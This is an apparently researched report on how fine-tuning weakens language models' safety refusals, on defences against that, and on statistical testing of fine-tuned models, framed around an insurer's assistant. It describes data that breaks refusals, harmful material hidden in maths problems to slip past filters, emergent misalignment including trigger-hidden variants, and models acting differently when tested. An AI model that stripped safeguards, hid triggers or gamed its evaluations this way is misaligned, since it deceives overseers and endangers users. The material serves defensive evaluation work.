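When the words were always at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore them there and keep its other refusals. It could not do this when the words were scattered. The team concluded that refusals weaken broadly only if the model initially refuses many of the training requests and cannot learn a narrow rule for answering them. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are informative.

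The team then rewrote whole instructions to make refusals more likely, and measured their success by the refusal loss:

L = −(1/n) ln P(r | x)

Four training sets each paired 100 rewritten requests with the same set of answers. The sets differed in how likely the original model was to respond to the requests with a fixed refusal sentence. Across the sets, the typical probability per token of that sentence rose from 30% to 77%, and the harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03 out of 5.

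Wang and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca data did almost no damage. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.13 after training on a cleaned version, compared with 2.82 for the rewritten requests. Cao and colleagues, who also used adapters, found large safety losses from Alpaca in the same model. The cleaned data and differences in training settings and scoring may each explain part of the disagreement between the studies. If the offset account were the whole explanation, training on requests that a model already answers should do little harm, so the offset is probably one cause among several.

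The insurer can check its exposure by sending its customers' questions to the base model and counting the refusals. Apertus 1.5, which refused most of OR-Bench's hard questions, might refuse many about arson or burglary. Training on the staff's answers would then tend to reduce those refusals. The change might be limited to insurance questions, but the insurer would have to test the model to find out.

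### Does safety occupy a separate part of the weights?

Another explanation is that safety and task skills depend on the same directions, which are particular combinations of increases and decreases across many weights, so improving one disturbs the other. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory in which the severity of this trade-off depends partly on how similar the safety data and the task data are. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses the term "elasticity" for a related idea, that a model drifts back towards its pre-trained state because pre-training used much more data than later training.

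Some evidence suggests that a model's safety behaviour depends on specific directions in weight space. *AsFT* (2025) reports that penalising weight changes in directions thought to be harmful reduced harmful answers and preserved accuracy on the new task, while penalising changes in a different direction left harmful answers common.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion from tests on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found the k strongest directions in the weight change that safety training had produced, and used them to split each later fine-tuning change Δ in two:

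Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ, where P = UUᵀ

The columns of U are the k directions. PΔ is the part of the change along them, and (I − P)Δ is the rest. If the directions were specific to safety, removing PΔ should have made a model safer without making it worse at its task.

The team trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed PΔ, which reduced harmful answers and mathematical ability together. Removing randomly chosen directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly but reduced mathematical ability less. In another test, the researchers compared keeping only PΔ with keeping only an equally large part of the change along random directions. Models that kept PΔ were more harmful after harmful training and better at mathematics after mathematics training. Any change along PΔ's directions seems to have a large effect.

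Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal patterns. This and the almost perfect probes of Cao and colleagues can both be true, because two groups of requests can vary along the same main directions and still have different averages, and a probe needs only that difference to tell them apart. Similarly, refusals can be unusually sensitive to changes in the last layer, as Guo and colleagues found, even if the weights there also serve other purposes.

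The best way to repair a model's refusals depends on whether safety is separable. If it is, a developer could calculate the harmful part of a fine-tuning change and subtract it, with no new training and little loss of skill. If safety is entangled with everything else, any subtraction strong enough to restore refusals will also remove some of what the model learned, so the developer would do better to teach the refusals again with safety examples. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues do not rule out subtraction, because *AsFT* shows that a well-chosen restriction can work in some models. The insurer should measure both refusals and accuracy after any such repair.

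### Which harmless data does the most damage?

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for the most damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any that contained harmful material. They scored each example z by its self-influence:

S(z) = g(z) · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for that example, so S(z) is the gradient's squared length. An example with a high S(z) is an outlier that would change the model unusually strongly. More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much less safe, which fits the first-words explanation, but it also made the model answer almost everything in a word or two. The team therefore ranked examples by ln(S(z) + 1) + ln(answer length + 1), which favours longer answers.

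They then fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5:

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The outliers did about as much damage as openly harmful examples, which gave a score of 3.55. Moderation software flagged very few of the outliers. They also weakened the safety of other models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is the same size as the insurer's model and was trained with an adapter. When outliers made up just 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples, the resulting model was still clearly more harmful than one trained on random examples.

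Other ways of choosing examples also work. Guan and colleagues tested an earlier method that picks harmless examples resembling harmful ones, and it gave scores of 3.52 and 3.40. *GradShield*, by Hu and colleagues, scores each example by how far its gradient would push the model away from safe answers.

But removing outliers would not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. When they selected examples using Guan and colleagues' method, the figure was 66.7%. In a version of the model with extra safety training, the examples selected as safest weakened safety more than random ones did.

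The insurer's logs probably contain many replies such as "Yes" or "Done". The insurer could drop them or join them to the next message with almost no effort, but nobody has measured how much a small share of short replies matters in a large dataset.

### Training settings and model size

The same data can do very different amounts of damage depending on how a developer trains the model:

- Learning rate and batch size: Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update) generally did more harm. Guan and colleagues saw harmfulness climb with the learning rate and then level off above 0.00005. They suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution.
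- Number of passes: the evidence conflicts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one pass and five, and another in which it tended to rise. Stopping early offers limited protection. In the adapter runs that ended with weaker refusals, Cao and colleagues found that a median of 9 of the final 22 points of damage had appeared after only 200 examples.
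- Adapter or full fine-tuning: adapters usually do less damage, but the advantage shrinks with more data. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiments of Guo and colleagues, unsafe answers reached 2.4% with an adapter and 75.4% with full fine-tuning after 100 examples. After 5,000, the figures were 44.8% and 71.2%.
- Model size: larger models may lose less, but the pattern is uneven. After training on varied instructions, Qwen3-8B answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B answered 13% to 22%. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 36% in its worst run.
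- Chance: Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. The results for the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

The insurer has chosen an adapter, which helps, but its dataset of 20,000 conversations is four times the size of the largest one Guo and colleagues used. It also has to test every adapter it trains, because a second run on the same conversations could produce a much less safe model than the first.

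### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments above, models became more willing to do what a user asked. Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

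Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so learning to program was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational did not change either, so the flawed code alone was not enough, and the context in which the assistant supplied it mattered. According to Guo and colleagues, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow training that disturbs internal features on which safety also depends. If so, the effect would be related to the safety loss from harmless data.

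The change can also stay hidden. In a separate experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The models then gave troubling answers to general questions only with the trigger, so a test without it would miss the change.

For the insurer, the closest equivalent to insecure code would be conversations in which staff misled customers, for example by inventing reasons to reject valid claims. No published experiment here used insurance data, so the size of the risk is unknown. The insurer should remove these conversations anyway, because an assistant that copied them would mislead customers even if it behaved the same on other subjects. A content filter would probably miss them, since they contain no dangerous requests or offensive words.

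## Which methods preserve safety behaviour during fine-tuning?

Several methods greatly reduce the loss of safety behaviour in published tests, often with little loss of accuracy, but none has worked on every model and dataset tried. A developer can harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it. The organisation doing the fine-tuning can mix in other examples, penalise drift from the base model, remove the most damaging data, or try to repair the model afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on deliberately contaminated data. An organisation with harmless data should therefore measure the effect of any method it uses, and put separate filters around the finished model.

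### Before fine-tuning: Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine and Booster change the original safety training so that its effects persist through later training. The developer does the extra work once, and customers then fine-tune the model as usual.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning data shifts the model's internal numbers for dangerous requests, and they think this shift causes the loss of refusals. Vaccine gets the model used to such shifts. Each training step has two passes:

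1. The developer runs a batch of dangerous requests with safe answers and calculates the small shift that would most increase the model's error: e = ρ × g / |g|. Here g is the gradient with respect to the internal numbers, and ρ sets the size of the shift.
2. The developer adds that shift, runs the batch again and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway.

*Vaccine* applied its method to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, of which 90% taught it to classify film reviews and 10% were harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 48.2% of harmful requests, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training. Its accuracy on reviews was 93.8%, compared with 94.4%, and each training step took twice as long. Even before the fine-tuning, the model with Vaccine gave 43.8% unsafe answers, which is a poor starting point. A later variant, *Targeted Vaccine*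 (2024), saves memory by shifting only some layers.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the harmful training itself. They minimise:

f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/|∇h(w)|)]

f is the model's error on safe answers and h its error on harmful ones. The bracket measures how much one small training step of size α on harmful data would improve the model at giving harmful answers. Keeping that improvement small makes harmful data a slow teacher. In a similar test with film reviews, Booster cut unsafe answers from 33.7% to 8.3% without reducing accuracy. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

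The weight λ needs careful tuning. The share of unsafe answers was 5.2% at λ = 20 but 77.2% at λ = 100, probably because the extra term outweighed the safety training.

Booster has not solved the insurer's problem, for three reasons. Its protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew, and with 2,500 examples, 50.9% of answers were unsafe, compared with 75.3% without Booster. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions and the test task most like customer conversations, it reduced unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. When the film reviews contained no harmful examples, only 1.3% of the undefended model's answers were unsafe, so there was almost no loss of safety for Booster to prevent.

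Vaccine and Booster can share one training step. When Huang and colleagues combined them, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 45.1% with Booster alone to 41.2%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built their own combination and then fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool scored its answers as safer than those of either method alone (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine, where lower is safer). But the model refused only two of ten harmful requests, while Booster alone refused five. A second run of the same combination refused four. The experiment used only ten prompts, had no undefended run and did not measure task accuracy, so it cannot establish that the combination's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Akram and colleagues call the trade-off between safer content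 and refusals an observed pattern rather than an established one.

### During fine-tuning: a penalty for drifting

The basic way to protect a model during fine-tuning is to add a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_task + λ × D

L_task is the model's error on the fine-tuning data. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' predictions on a set of safety prompts, and λ is the weight on D.

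Suppose the base model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "I" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, and a change to the weights would shift these to 80% and 20%. D would then be about 0.094. If the same change reduced the task error by 0.05, training would make this change when λ is 0.1, because the penalty is only 0.009, but not when λ is 1, because the penalty is 0.094. A larger λ therefore keeps the model closer to its original refusals but stops it from learning some of the task.

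Even a very large λ cannot make the model safer than the base model. The Vaccine experiments show this with a related penalty on changes to important weights. The base model gave unsafe answers 43.8% of the time. After fine-tuning with the lowest penalty setting, the model gave unsafe answers 48.8% of the time and classified 93.6% of reviews correctly. With a setting a million times higher, it gave unsafe answers 43.0% of the time, roughly the same as the base model, but classified only 54.4% of reviews correctly.

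The choice of prompts for the penalty also matters. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) calculates the penalty on the fine-tuning data instead of on safety prompts. With an adapter, this doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off gives the base model's predictions. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of subtly bad medical advice, 19.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 1.6% with it.

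Whether the penalty hindered learning depended on the task. When the team gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%. The penalty seems to block tasks that contradict what the model already does, and answering questions about policies mostly doesn't contradict it. A penalty on separate safety prompts should interfere even less, since it doesn't constrain the answers to customers. The insurer would have to use the penalty in every later update, because earlier work cited by Kaczér and colleagues found that misalignment spread again after a little training without it.

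### Mixing in other examples

An organisation can get some of the same protection by adding examples to its data. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary harmless instructions with good answers, equal to 5% of the medical data. Random ones cut the share of misaligned answers from 19.8% to 4.4%, and specially chosen ones cut it to 1.5%. They chose examples by:

s = (L_m − L_a) / (L_a + ε)

L_m is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models on the example's answer, L_a is the safe model's error on the same answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L_a from distorting the ranking. A high s means that a safe model would probably write the answer and a misaligned one would not. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which the team removed because they made the model's other answers less coherent. For the insurer, 5% would mean 1,000 extra examples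 and about 5% more training time.

Adding safety examples, which show the model refusing harmful requests, to the fine-tuning data has had mixed results. Hu and colleagues, who developed the filter GradShield, tested this approach while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries. When they added 100 examples that contained nothing openly harmful but taught the assistant an obedient new identity, the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 75% of harmful requests. Including 100 safety examples reduced this to 8%. When the 100 bad examples were openly harmful, the safety examples only reduced the failure rate from 98% to 93%.

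A more elaborate method, Lisa, alternates between training steps on safety data and steps on the task, with a penalty for changing the model's weights too much in either. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Lisa still helps when only a tenth of the steps use safety data. In the Booster experiments, Lisa cut the share of unsafe answers from 33.7% to 23.7%.

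### Filtering examples by their predicted effect

GradShield estimates how much each training example would weaken refusals, whatever its text looks like. It works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune on all the data and test the model's safety. If it passes, stop.
2. Take one harmful request and define a safety score for the original model, S = score for "I" − score for "Sure", using the scores by which the model chooses its first word.
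3. For each training example, calculate H = g · ∇S. Here g is the example's gradient as the training algorithm would apply it, and ∇S is the direction in the weights that most increases safety. Training moves the weights against g, so a high H means that the example would push safety down.
4. Remove the examples with unusually high H. The cut-off is normally two standard deviations above the mean, unless the scores form two distinct groups, in which case it goes between them.
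5. Fine-tune the original model again on what is left, and adjust the cut-off if the model fails a test of safety or of task performance.

Calculating H for every example takes about as long as one pass of training. One harmful request is enough to calculate it, because scores from a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others.

With the obedient-identity examples, GradShield cut the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 75% to 1%. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, reduced it only to 53% because there was little harmful content to find. The quality of the summaries did not change. Even when 90% of the data was harmful, two rounds of filtering cut the share from 97% to 25%.

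The method needs a starting model that is already safe and a test that reliably detects unsafe behaviour. It also assumes that a minority of examples causes most of the damage. If the insurer's 20,000 scores followed a single bell curve, the usual cut-off would remove about 455 conversations. The rest could still weaken refusals, as the safest-looking Alpaca examples did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

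### Harmful material inside a useful example

Filters that accept or reject whole examples have trouble when one example contains both good and bad material. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, placed harmful questions and answers among school mathematics problems. Two screening models blocked far less of this material than when it stood alone. Filters could miss a bad passage in a long customer conversation in the same way.

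Their defence, DR-SFT, works on single tokens. It compares the safe original model with a copy that the researchers deliberately made unsafe. At the settings they used, it multiplies the training signal from each token by roughly:

m = 2p / (p + q), up to a maximum of 1

p is the token's probability in the safe model and q its probability in the unsafe copy. If both models find a token equally likely, m is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe copy 50%, m is 0.04, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

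When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on mathematics problems with hidden harmful content, DR-SFT cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 42.2% to 1.3%, while the model's mathematics score fell from 40.6% to 38.1%. DR-SFT helped much less when Gemma 3 4B was trained on dialogue summaries with hidden harmful content, cutting the share from 90.0% to 75.4%. An and colleagues warn that the method may miss kinds of harm that the unsafe copy never learned.

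They also fine-tuned on dialogue summaries alone, the test most relevant to the insurer because the data was harmless. DR-SFT cut the rate from 22.1% to 2.1% in the Llama model, but only from 24.8% to 13.6% in Gemma and from 20.5% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. The summaries' quality scores fell by one to three points.

### After fine-tuning: moving back or training again

Safe LoRA repairs an adapter without any training. For each layer, it subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards to get a safety direction. Where the adapter's change to a layer agrees poorly with this direction, it keeps only the part of the change that agrees. The survey reports that Safe LoRA kept models about as safe as the original in its developers' tests. Hu and colleagues found much less benefit with its default settings. It reduced failures to refuse from 75% to 62% with the obedient-identity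 data, and did not reduce them with openly harmful examples.

Merging back towards the base model is even simpler. With an adapter, the insurer can replace W + BA with W + cBA and choose a c between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0 restores the base model, while 0.7 keeps 70% of the change in weights. Trying several values takes minutes of computing plus testing time. Accuracy will probably fall along with the harm, as the results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest.

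Other methods make smaller changes to the model. Antidote zeroes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, and NLSR replaces damaged neurons with those of a safer reference model. Both act after fine-tuning, so they depend less on the customer's training settings. According to the survey, defences applied earlier weakened sharply at higher learning rates or with more passes over the data, while Antidote stayed stable.

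Repeating the safety training is the most direct repair. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough after a short fine-tuning run. A longer run may need more, but too many could make the assistant refuse harmless questions. The insurer would have to repeat both its accuracy test and its safety test afterwards.

### How the methods compare

Each row is comparable only with its own undefended run. The Vaccine and Booster rows count answers that a moderation model judged unsafe. The three Qwen rows count misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and their task scores come from separate runs on harmless data. The four Llama 3.1 rows count answers without a refusal phrase. Most rows report a single run, but the Llama 3.1 rows are averages of five runs.

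| Method | Model and fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers: undefended → defended | Task score: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B; film reviews, 10% harmful data | 55.2% → 48.2% | 94.4% → 93.8% |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B; film reviews, 10% harmful data | 33.7% → 8.3% | 93.1% → 93.2% |
| Vaccine and Booster, by Akram and colleagues | Llama-2-7B; harmful data only | No undefended run; 8 of 10 not refused | Not measured |
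| Penalty on drift | Qwen2.5-7B; bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | Faroese: 41.6% → 44.6%; new arithmetic: 30.0% → 0% |
| 5% chosen ordinary examples | Qwen2.5-7B; bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.5% | Faroese: 41.6% → 40.3%; new arithmetic: 30.0% → 36.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | Qwen2.5-7B; bad medical advice | 19.8% → 9.8% | Faroese: 41.6% → 43.0%; new arithmetic: 30.0% → 34.6% |
| 100 safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B; summaries and obedient-identity data | 75% → 8% | 0.51 → 0.51 |
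| Safety prefix | Llama 3.1 8B; summaries and obedient-identity data | 75% → 11% | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| GradShield | Llama 3.1 8B; summaries and obedient-identity data | 75% → 1% | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Safe LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B; summaries and obedient-identity data | 75% → 62% | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| DR-SFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat; harmless summaries only | 22.1% → 2.1% | 51.6 → 50.4 |

### Simple measures for any organisation

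The insurer should first check whether it needs to fine-tune at all. It could have software search its policy documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt, along with a few good sample answers. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and so its trained refusals too. It makes each answer slower and more expensive, and somebody could plant a malicious instruction in a document. But if the base model answers 90% of the policy questions correctly this way, it meets the insurer's standard without fine-tuning.

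If the insurer does fine-tune, it could start with one pass over the data at a low learning rate, and add passes or raise the rate only if the assistant misses its accuracy standard. A low rate should also help any other defence the insurer uses.

Adding a safety instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. PTST, a method that Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the instruction out during fine-tuning and adds it only when the model is in use. BackdoorAlign teaches the model to associate a secret prefix with refusing harmful requests, and the operator puts that prefix before every conversation. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it needed only 11 safety examples to cut failures to refuse from 75% to 11%, though results varied widely between runs. When the fine-tuning data was openly harmful, it cut failures only from 98% to 84%.

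Inoculation prompting uses a system prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour in the data, and the operator removes that prompt when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the prompt, so that its general character changes less. Kaczér and colleagues used the prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant.", which halved misaligned answers after fine-tuning on the medical data and worked better on a 32-billion-parameter model. The method suits data with a known fault that the organisation cannot simply remove.

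### Filters around the model

A separate filter keeps working when the model's own refusals weaken, because fine-tuning does not change it. An input filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the customer. The output filter can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked innocent. Akram and colleagues also recommend adding one to defences like theirs.

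Suppose the insurer's assistant gives unsafe answers to 40 of 500 harmful requests, and an output filter catches 90% of those answers. Four would get through, or 0.8% of the requests. The real number could be higher, because a request worded to trick the model may also produce an answer that the filter misses. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would also block 100 of every 10,000, probably including some from people reporting a fire or an assault. The insurer should therefore test its filters on real claims questions. It should also have them check long messages in parts, because harmful text easily escaped the screening models when An and colleagues surrounded it with mathematics.

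### How far can the published results be trusted?

Critics object that researchers test these defences on small models and familiar data. The experiments described here used models of up to 32 billion parameters, less than half the size of the insurer's. Huang and colleagues took Booster's simulated harmful examples from the same collection as the later harmful fine-tuning data, so the defence was tested on material very similar to what it was trained with. The survey adds that papers use different models, data and measures, which prevents a fair comparison.

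Independent checks of these defences are rare, and their results are mixed. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark, reproduced a result for Targeted Vaccine on Llama-2-7B, with 7% harmful answers and 91.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. It also tested RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons that respond to harmful requests and is meant specifically for harmless fine-tuning data, but found no evidence that it helped, even with the original code. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left several newer defences out of its comparison, partly because none of their developers had published a model that others could test.

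The developers accept some of this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier defences of the same type failed in some cases, but argue that the research is still necessary because a defender who acts before fine-tuning cannot know what data will be used. Kaczér and colleagues limit their claims to the stress tests they ran. They also had a stronger model judge some of the answers again, which changed the scores but not the ranking of the methods. These are fair replies about the value of the research, but they don't give the insurer a reason to skip its own test.

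### What can a customer of a fine-tuning service do?

A customer without access to the model's weights can still use every method that works through data, prompts or filters. It can add ordinary and safety examples to its training data, remove very short replies, and screen the data for harmful content. It can also use a safety instruction or prefix and run its own filters on messages and answers. The customer can use inoculation prompting if the service accepts system prompts in the training data, and can lower the learning rate and the number of training passes if the service exposes those settings.

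The other methods depend on the provider. Only the provider can build Vaccine or Booster into a closed model, and penalising drift, GradShield and DR-SFT all need access to the training process. Safe LoRA and merging need the adapter, so a customer can use them only if the base model is public and the service lets customers download the adapter. A provider can penalise drift or add chosen examples for every customer at little extra cost, so the insurer should ask which of these the service applies by default and whether they could stop the assistant from learning its task.

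## How can an organisation test whether a fine-tuned model is still safe?

An organisation can send the same requests to the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the same settings, and compare the answers. It needs several hundred requests, because a fall from 98 refusals in 100 to 94 could easily be chance. Scores also depend on the sampling settings, the wording of the requests and the software that judges the answers. The comparison can still miss a backdoor, or a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The organisation also needs limits that it sets before training, monitoring after release, and an earlier version of the model that it can quickly restore.

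### Comparing two models on the same requests

A score for the fine-tuned model alone does not show what the training changed. If the insurer's assistant gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests, the base model might have done the same. Because the insurer keeps its adapter as a separate file, it can send every request twice, once with the adapter off and once with it on. Everything else should match the live assistant, including the system prompt, chat template, number of bits per weight and maximum answer length. The insurer should first run the test without its input and output filters, which could hide a change in the model, then repeat it with the filters on to measure what customers would receive.

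The test should cover six kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example for the insurer | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How to make a weapon | Useful help |
| Harmless but similar | How investigators recognise arson | A refusal |
| Long conversations | Fifteen ordinary questions about smoke alarms, then how to disable a neighbour's | Help that the model would have refused at the start |
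| Other languages | The harmful requests in each language that customers use | Useful help in any of them |
| Tool use | A customer's letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim | An attempt to approve it, whatever the model writes |
| The organisation's own risks | How to make old water damage look recent | Help with fraud, an invented policy term or another customer's details |

The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Public test sets can supply some of both kinds of request. XSTest, for example, contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

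Long conversations are harder to compare because the two models give different early answers and the conversations diverge. The insurer can give both models the same written history and compare only their final answers. It should also run some live conversations, with another model playing the customer, because a fixed history cannot show whether the assistant would have reached that point by itself.

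For other languages, a fluent speaker should check the translations and some of the judge's decisions. The insurer's assistant has no tools yet. If it gets access to the claims system, the insurer should test it on a copy of that system with invented claims and count the actions it attempts, because a model can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out.

The insurer also has to keep all test requests out of the training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends setting aside part of the data before training and using it to compare the new model with the base model. This held-out data works for testing accuracy, but the insurer's conversations contain hardly any harmful requests, so the safety test requests have to come from another source.

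### How many requests does the test need?

Suppose the base model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refuses 94 of another 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 100) = 0.028

The observed fall is 4 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so the test does not establish a decline.

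The number of requests per model needed to detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect the change four times in five. For a fall from 98% to 94%, n is 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370.

Sending the same requests to both models usually reduces the number of requests needed, because neither model can get a harder set than the other. The comparison then depends only on the requests where the models differ. If four requests changed from a refusal to an answer and none changed the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six it would be 3.1%. Detecting the fall from 98% to 94% takes about 190 shared requests if every change is for the worse, and about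 290 if 5% of requests change for the worse and 1% for the better.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 requests without a failure. So if a model has no failures in 300 requests, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

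The insurer's own limit was 20 unsafe answers to 500 harmful requests, after the base model gave 15. The chance of passing depends on the assistant's true rate of unsafe answers:

| True rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 92% |
| 4% | 56% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 6% | 3% |

The limit would stop most assistants that had become much worse, including the one that gave 40 unsafe answers. But an assistant could still pass if its true rate of unsafe answers had risen by one percentage point or more. Ruling out a rise that large with 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 3,600 independent requests per model, assuming the true rate had not changed. Ruling out a rise of two points or more would take about 900.

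Rewording the same requests is a poor way to reach these numbers, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The effective number of requests is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of requests, counting every version, m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is how strongly the results for those versions agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, fifty requests in ten versions each provide only about as much information as 91 independent requests.

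### How small choices change the score

These calculations account only for random variation in which requests are chosen. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured several other sources of variation. They made 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models (a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion) and tested them on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

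Repeated runs on the same model gave different scores, and fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than base models' scores. When asked to insult Asian students, one model criticised the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. If a request produces an unsafe answer one time in ten, a single attempt misses the problem 90% of the time and five attempts miss it 59% of the time. The insurer should therefore send each request to both models five times and report the range as well as the average. The five answers still count as one request in the sample size.

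Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Published safety tests have used values from 0.01 to 1.0, so their scores may not be comparable. The insurer should test both models at the temperature the live assistant uses. If customers could change the setting, it should test the extremes too.

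Chance during training also had a large effect. In the most extreme case, four passes through the Dolly dataset left the Llama model complying with 73% of harmful requests under one random seed and 82% under another, a gap of about 40 requests. The stage of training matters too. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model became more willing to help with harmful requests early in training and later largely recovered. The insurer therefore has to test the exact file it will release.

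Earlier research cited by Fraser and colleagues found that the system prompt, the chat template and the wording of the request also change the score. The insurer can write three versions of each request in advance, one in the style of its customers' messages, and give all three to both models. It should not drop or rewrite requests after seeing the answers.

### The judge and the test set can reverse the result

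Another model usually judges the answers, because reading thousands of them takes too long. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own judge, which had an agreement of 81% with human labels on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. The measured rate of unsafe answers depends on the judge's errors:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p is the true rate, s is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With s at 90% and f at 2%, true rates of 3% and 8% would appear as 4.6% and 9.0%. The judge slightly understates the difference, but the comparison still works. It stops working if fine-tuning changes the style of the answers and f changes with it. If f rose to 10% for the fine-tuned model alone, a true rate of 3% would appear as 12.4%.

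*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this. After a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained this way had lost the ability to answer safety questions properly and often replied with a single letter, and the judge model, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

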